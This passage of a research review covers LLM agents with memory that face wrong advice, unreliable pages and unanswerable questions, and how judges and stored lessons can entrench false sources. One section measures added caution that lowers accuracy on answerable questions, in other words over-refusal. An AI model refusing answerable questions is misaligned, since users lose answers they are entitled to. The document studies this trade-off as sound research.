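The model takes advice only if this is at least κ. With κ = 0.6, ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.2, *T* must be at least 0.4. For a better model with κ = 0.8, *T* must be at least 0.67, because good advice helps that model less while bad advice does just as much harm.

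The researchers replaced varying shares of the advice, from none to all of it, with fluent wrong answers. The table shows Qwen3-14B's accuracy on the harder group of tasks, in percent. The model scored 66.5% without any advice.

| Share of advice replaced | Advice, no memory | Advice with memory | Questions on which it took advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 69.8 | 76.1 | 90% |
| 25% | 65.6 | 72.8 | 83% |
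| 50% | 60.4 | 71.6 | 76% |
| 75% | 55.2 | 69.9 | 61% |
| 100% | 50.6 | 68.6 | 21% |

Memory raised the score by 6.3 points when none of the advice had been replaced and by 18 points when all of it had. But the 18-point gain came mostly from the model ignoring the advisers, and the model scored only 2.1 points higher than it did without advice. A version that had the memory but could not refuse advice scored lower than the model without advice when most of the advice was bad.

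In another of their experiments, a lead agent sent parts of MuSiQue questions to several worker agents, trying one after another until a checker accepted the result. With memory, the lead agent found a capable worker sooner. But once it had tried every worker, all the methods approached the same ceiling, the share of questions that at least one worker could solve.

Agreement between sources is only useful if they don't tend to make the same mistakes. *Σ-Mem* (Feng, Yang and Poria, 2026) therefore recorded which models were usually right or wrong together, as well as how often each was right. In one test where the reliable model changed, this raised the accuracy of a very small central model from 46.2 to 71.1 percent. Σ-Mem and BaRe-Mem both learned from verified answers, but feedback on only about 170 questions, less than 1 percent of the total, clearly helped BaRe-Mem.

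### Consulting better sources without a detected gain

Knowing which agents to consult may not make an agent's answers more accurate. In *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain in Answer Accuracy*, Chu, Joseph and colleagues (2026) gave six agents one passage each for every HotpotQA question. The same two agents always got passages containing evidence and the other four got distractors, but nobody told the agents this. In each of three rounds, every agent chose one peer, saw that peer's previous answer, and revised its own.

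A selection algorithm learned from 40 questions which choices had led to good revisions. The researchers then tested it on 40 more questions, with either this record or an empty one, and repeated the experiment 12 times with different assignments. The learned record raised the share of choices that went to another agent with evidence by 4.9 percentage points on Qwen3-32B (95 percent confidence interval 0.8 to 9.0) and by 4.1 points on Gemma-4-31B (1.8 to 6.4).

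The final answers did not clearly improve. The F1 score changed by −1.3 points on Qwen3-32B (−3.2 to +0.6) and by +0.2 on Gemma (−0.6 to +1.0). With memory, the Qwen3-32B agents saw an answer better than their own in 20.9 percent of consultations, compared with 18.7 percent without it. But when two answers differed, the agents adopted the other answer only about a quarter of the time. In terms of the simple model, memory helped them find the truth a little more often, but they still often failed to prefer it.

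This result is only weak evidence that such memory is useless. If the agents adopted the additional better answers at their usual rate, they could hardly gain more than two points over three rounds, too little for the experiment to detect reliably. The agents also saw only short answers, with no passage or reasoning to help them judge who was right.

Chu and colleagues then moved the evidence to two other agents, using the smaller Qwen3.5-9B. With the old record of which agents were reliable, F1 was 1.5 points lower than with an empty record (−2.8 to −0.2). When the evidence stayed where it was, the loss was 0.1 points, and the difference between the two losses could be due to chance. Still, a record of who is reliable can go out of date like any other lesson.

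### Learning when not to answer

When an agent can't reach a truthful source, the best it can do is decline to answer. It can do this without knowing the truth, as long as it recognises that its evidence is too weak. In *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether stored guidance helps an agent recognise such cases. Their agents searched Wikipedia and learned from 200 questions. Half of the 400 test questions were unanswerable, for example because they contained a false premise.

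The table covers DeepSeek-V3.2 on KUQ, one of the question sets. An acceptable response to an unanswerable question is a refusal or a request for clarification.

| Help for the agent | Acceptable responses, unanswerable questions | Correct answers, answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5% | 51.0% |
| ExpeL | 33.0% | 51.5% |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 35.8% | 49.3% |
| Workflows in the researchers' own format | 60.8% | 50.2% |
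| Instruction written by people | 60.7% | 44.7% |
| The same instruction and ExpeL | 87.5% | 38.0% |

It is easy to make an agent more cautious but harder to make it cautious only on questions it can't answer. The written instruction tripled acceptable responses to unanswerable questions but lowered performance on answerable ones by 6.3 points. The researchers' own workflows did just as well on unanswerable questions and lowered performance on answerable ones by less than one point. With Qwen3-235B, though, the same kind of workflow raised acceptable responses only from 20.2 to 30.8 percent.

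Whether memory helps overall depends on how many of users' questions are unanswerable. On average across four published memory methods and two question sets, memory raised DeepSeek-V3.2's rate of acceptable responses to unanswerable questions by 11.3 points and lowered its accuracy on answerable ones by 2.1 points. If both kinds of success count equally, memory gives a net gain when more than 16 percent of questions are unanswerable. For Qwen3-235B, which gained 2.9 points and lost 2.5, the threshold is 46 percent. Guidance learned on one question set also transferred poorly to another.

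Tan and colleagues tested how the guidance worked by giving the agent the lessons only when it answered, using search records it had collected without them. They also tried the reverse, giving it the lessons only while it searched. The first arrangement kept more of the benefit, so the lessons seem to have mainly changed how the agent treated its evidence.

These questions were unanswerable because facts were missing or the wording was faulty, and the researchers planted no false documents. An agent that has learned to decline when it finds no answer may still answer confidently based on a false document.

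### Scoring sources during the task

An agent can also assess its sources without stored lessons. In *VeriTrace*, Zhao, Long and colleagues (2026) built a research agent that gives every page it reads two scores from 1 to 5, one for relevance and one for credibility. The scores follow the CRAAP test, a checklist librarians use to assess sources.

The two ratings determine the next search. If the pages are relevant and credible, the agent looks for more of the same kind. If they are relevant but not credible, it checks the claim against more authoritative sources. It tries another type of source when it can't open a page, and it broadens its search when the results are irrelevant, unless they contain an unexpected finding worth following. When two findings conflict, it keeps both and records the contradiction. These rules are part of the harness, so the agent can apply them on its first task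 and on sites it has never seen.

On DeepResearch Bench, VeriTrace scored 52.6 for overall report quality, compared with 50.8 for the best rival system using the same model. Without the ratings-based choice of searches, the score fell by about 2 points, the agent made 22 percent more searches, and 14 of 100 reports were unfinished after 90 minutes. That version lacked both the relevance and credibility ratings, so the experiment can't show how much the credibility rating contributed.

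The benchmark's main scores measure qualities such as insight and readability, not whether the report is true. Its separate citation check found that 68.5 percent of the citations from this version of VeriTrace were accurate, a lower share than for several other systems that used different models. Nobody has tested VeriTrace's rule for doubtful sources on planted falsehoods. The rule would probably catch an anonymous post more often than a false paper from a respectable-looking publisher. The information limit also applies, since checking a claim against better sources helps only if the agent can reach them.

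### How a false source becomes a false lesson

A memory of reliable sources can make matters worse if it is built from wrong verdicts. Suppose an agent looks up the year a company was founded, and a business directory gives the wrong one. The agent answers with that year and cites the directory. If the judge checks only whether the cited page supports the answer, it accepts the run. The model that writes the lessons then records the directory as a good source for founding dates. On the next such question, the agent goes to the directory first and stops there, so it is less likely to find a page that contradicts it. If the judge accepts that run too, the lesson gains support.

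How much an agent can learn about a source depends on the judge. Suppose a source is right a share *a* of the time, and the judge accepts a share *s* of right answers and a share *f* of wrong ones. The source's apparent success rate is then

*as* + (1 − *a*)*f* = *f* + *a*(*s* − *f*).

If a judge accepts 90 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones, a source that is right 90 percent of the time appears to succeed 84 percent of the time, and one that is right 60 percent of the time appears to succeed 66 percent. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 18, but the better source still scores higher. If the judge checks answers only against the page they came from, it accepts right and wrong answers equally often. The gap then disappears, and the agent cannot learn which source is better from any number of past runs.

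Several studies describe parts of this loop. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) compared a driving agent's normal memory with a version in which the stored runs were always correct. The agent with normal memory soon performed worse, because wrong records influenced new runs, which it then stored as well. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes errors that only affect later runs from those that also affect the lessons written from those runs. It adds that such feedback does not necessarily grow.

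The share of false records in a store can grow a great deal, however. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), an agent repeatedly retrieved a few records from a store, answered a question and added a new record. No attacker added anything after the start, and the agent wrote every later false record by mistake. The store still became 99 percent false in one test. Accepting only records that agreed with the majority did not help, because once most of the store was false, this check accepted false records and rejected corrections. A search agent also reads new pages from outside its memory, so its store would probably not deteriorate as far.

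The loop is harder to break once the memory no longer records where a claim came from. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that when a system merges and shortens its notes, a tentative finding can become a firm one and its origin can disappear. In *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms*, Ding and Wu (2026) tested six memory systems on 56 short histories in which facts changed or unreliable statements contradicted them. Most systems recalled a fact's current or previous value better than its source.

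Some systems that remember advisers have features that could weaken the loop. Σ-Mem gradually reduces the weight of old verdicts. The selection algorithm in Chu and colleagues' experiment gives a bonus to agents it has little data on, so it keeps checking alternatives. Neither feature would help much if the verdicts depended on the false source.

### The missing experiment

As of early December 2026, no published experiment seems to vary both the lessons a search agent has stored from its own runs and the reliability of the pages it finds. BaRe-Mem and RA-RAG come closest. BaRe-Mem's sources were other language models, and it learned from verified answers. RA-RAG used documents, but it followed a fixed procedure and estimated reliability from questions written for that purpose.

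A direct test would run the same agent with and without stored lessons, on a truthful collection and on one with false documents. It would also have to vary where the falsehoods come from. The agent could learn to distrust particular publishers if the same few err in both the learning tasks and the test tasks, but if every falsehood comes from a new publisher, only general habits could help, such as checking summaries against original records.

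The test should also include more than one kind of judge. An agent that learns from correct answers could discover that summaries had misled it. If the judge checks only citations, the same agent might learn to trust the summaries because they lead to accepted answers in fewer searches.
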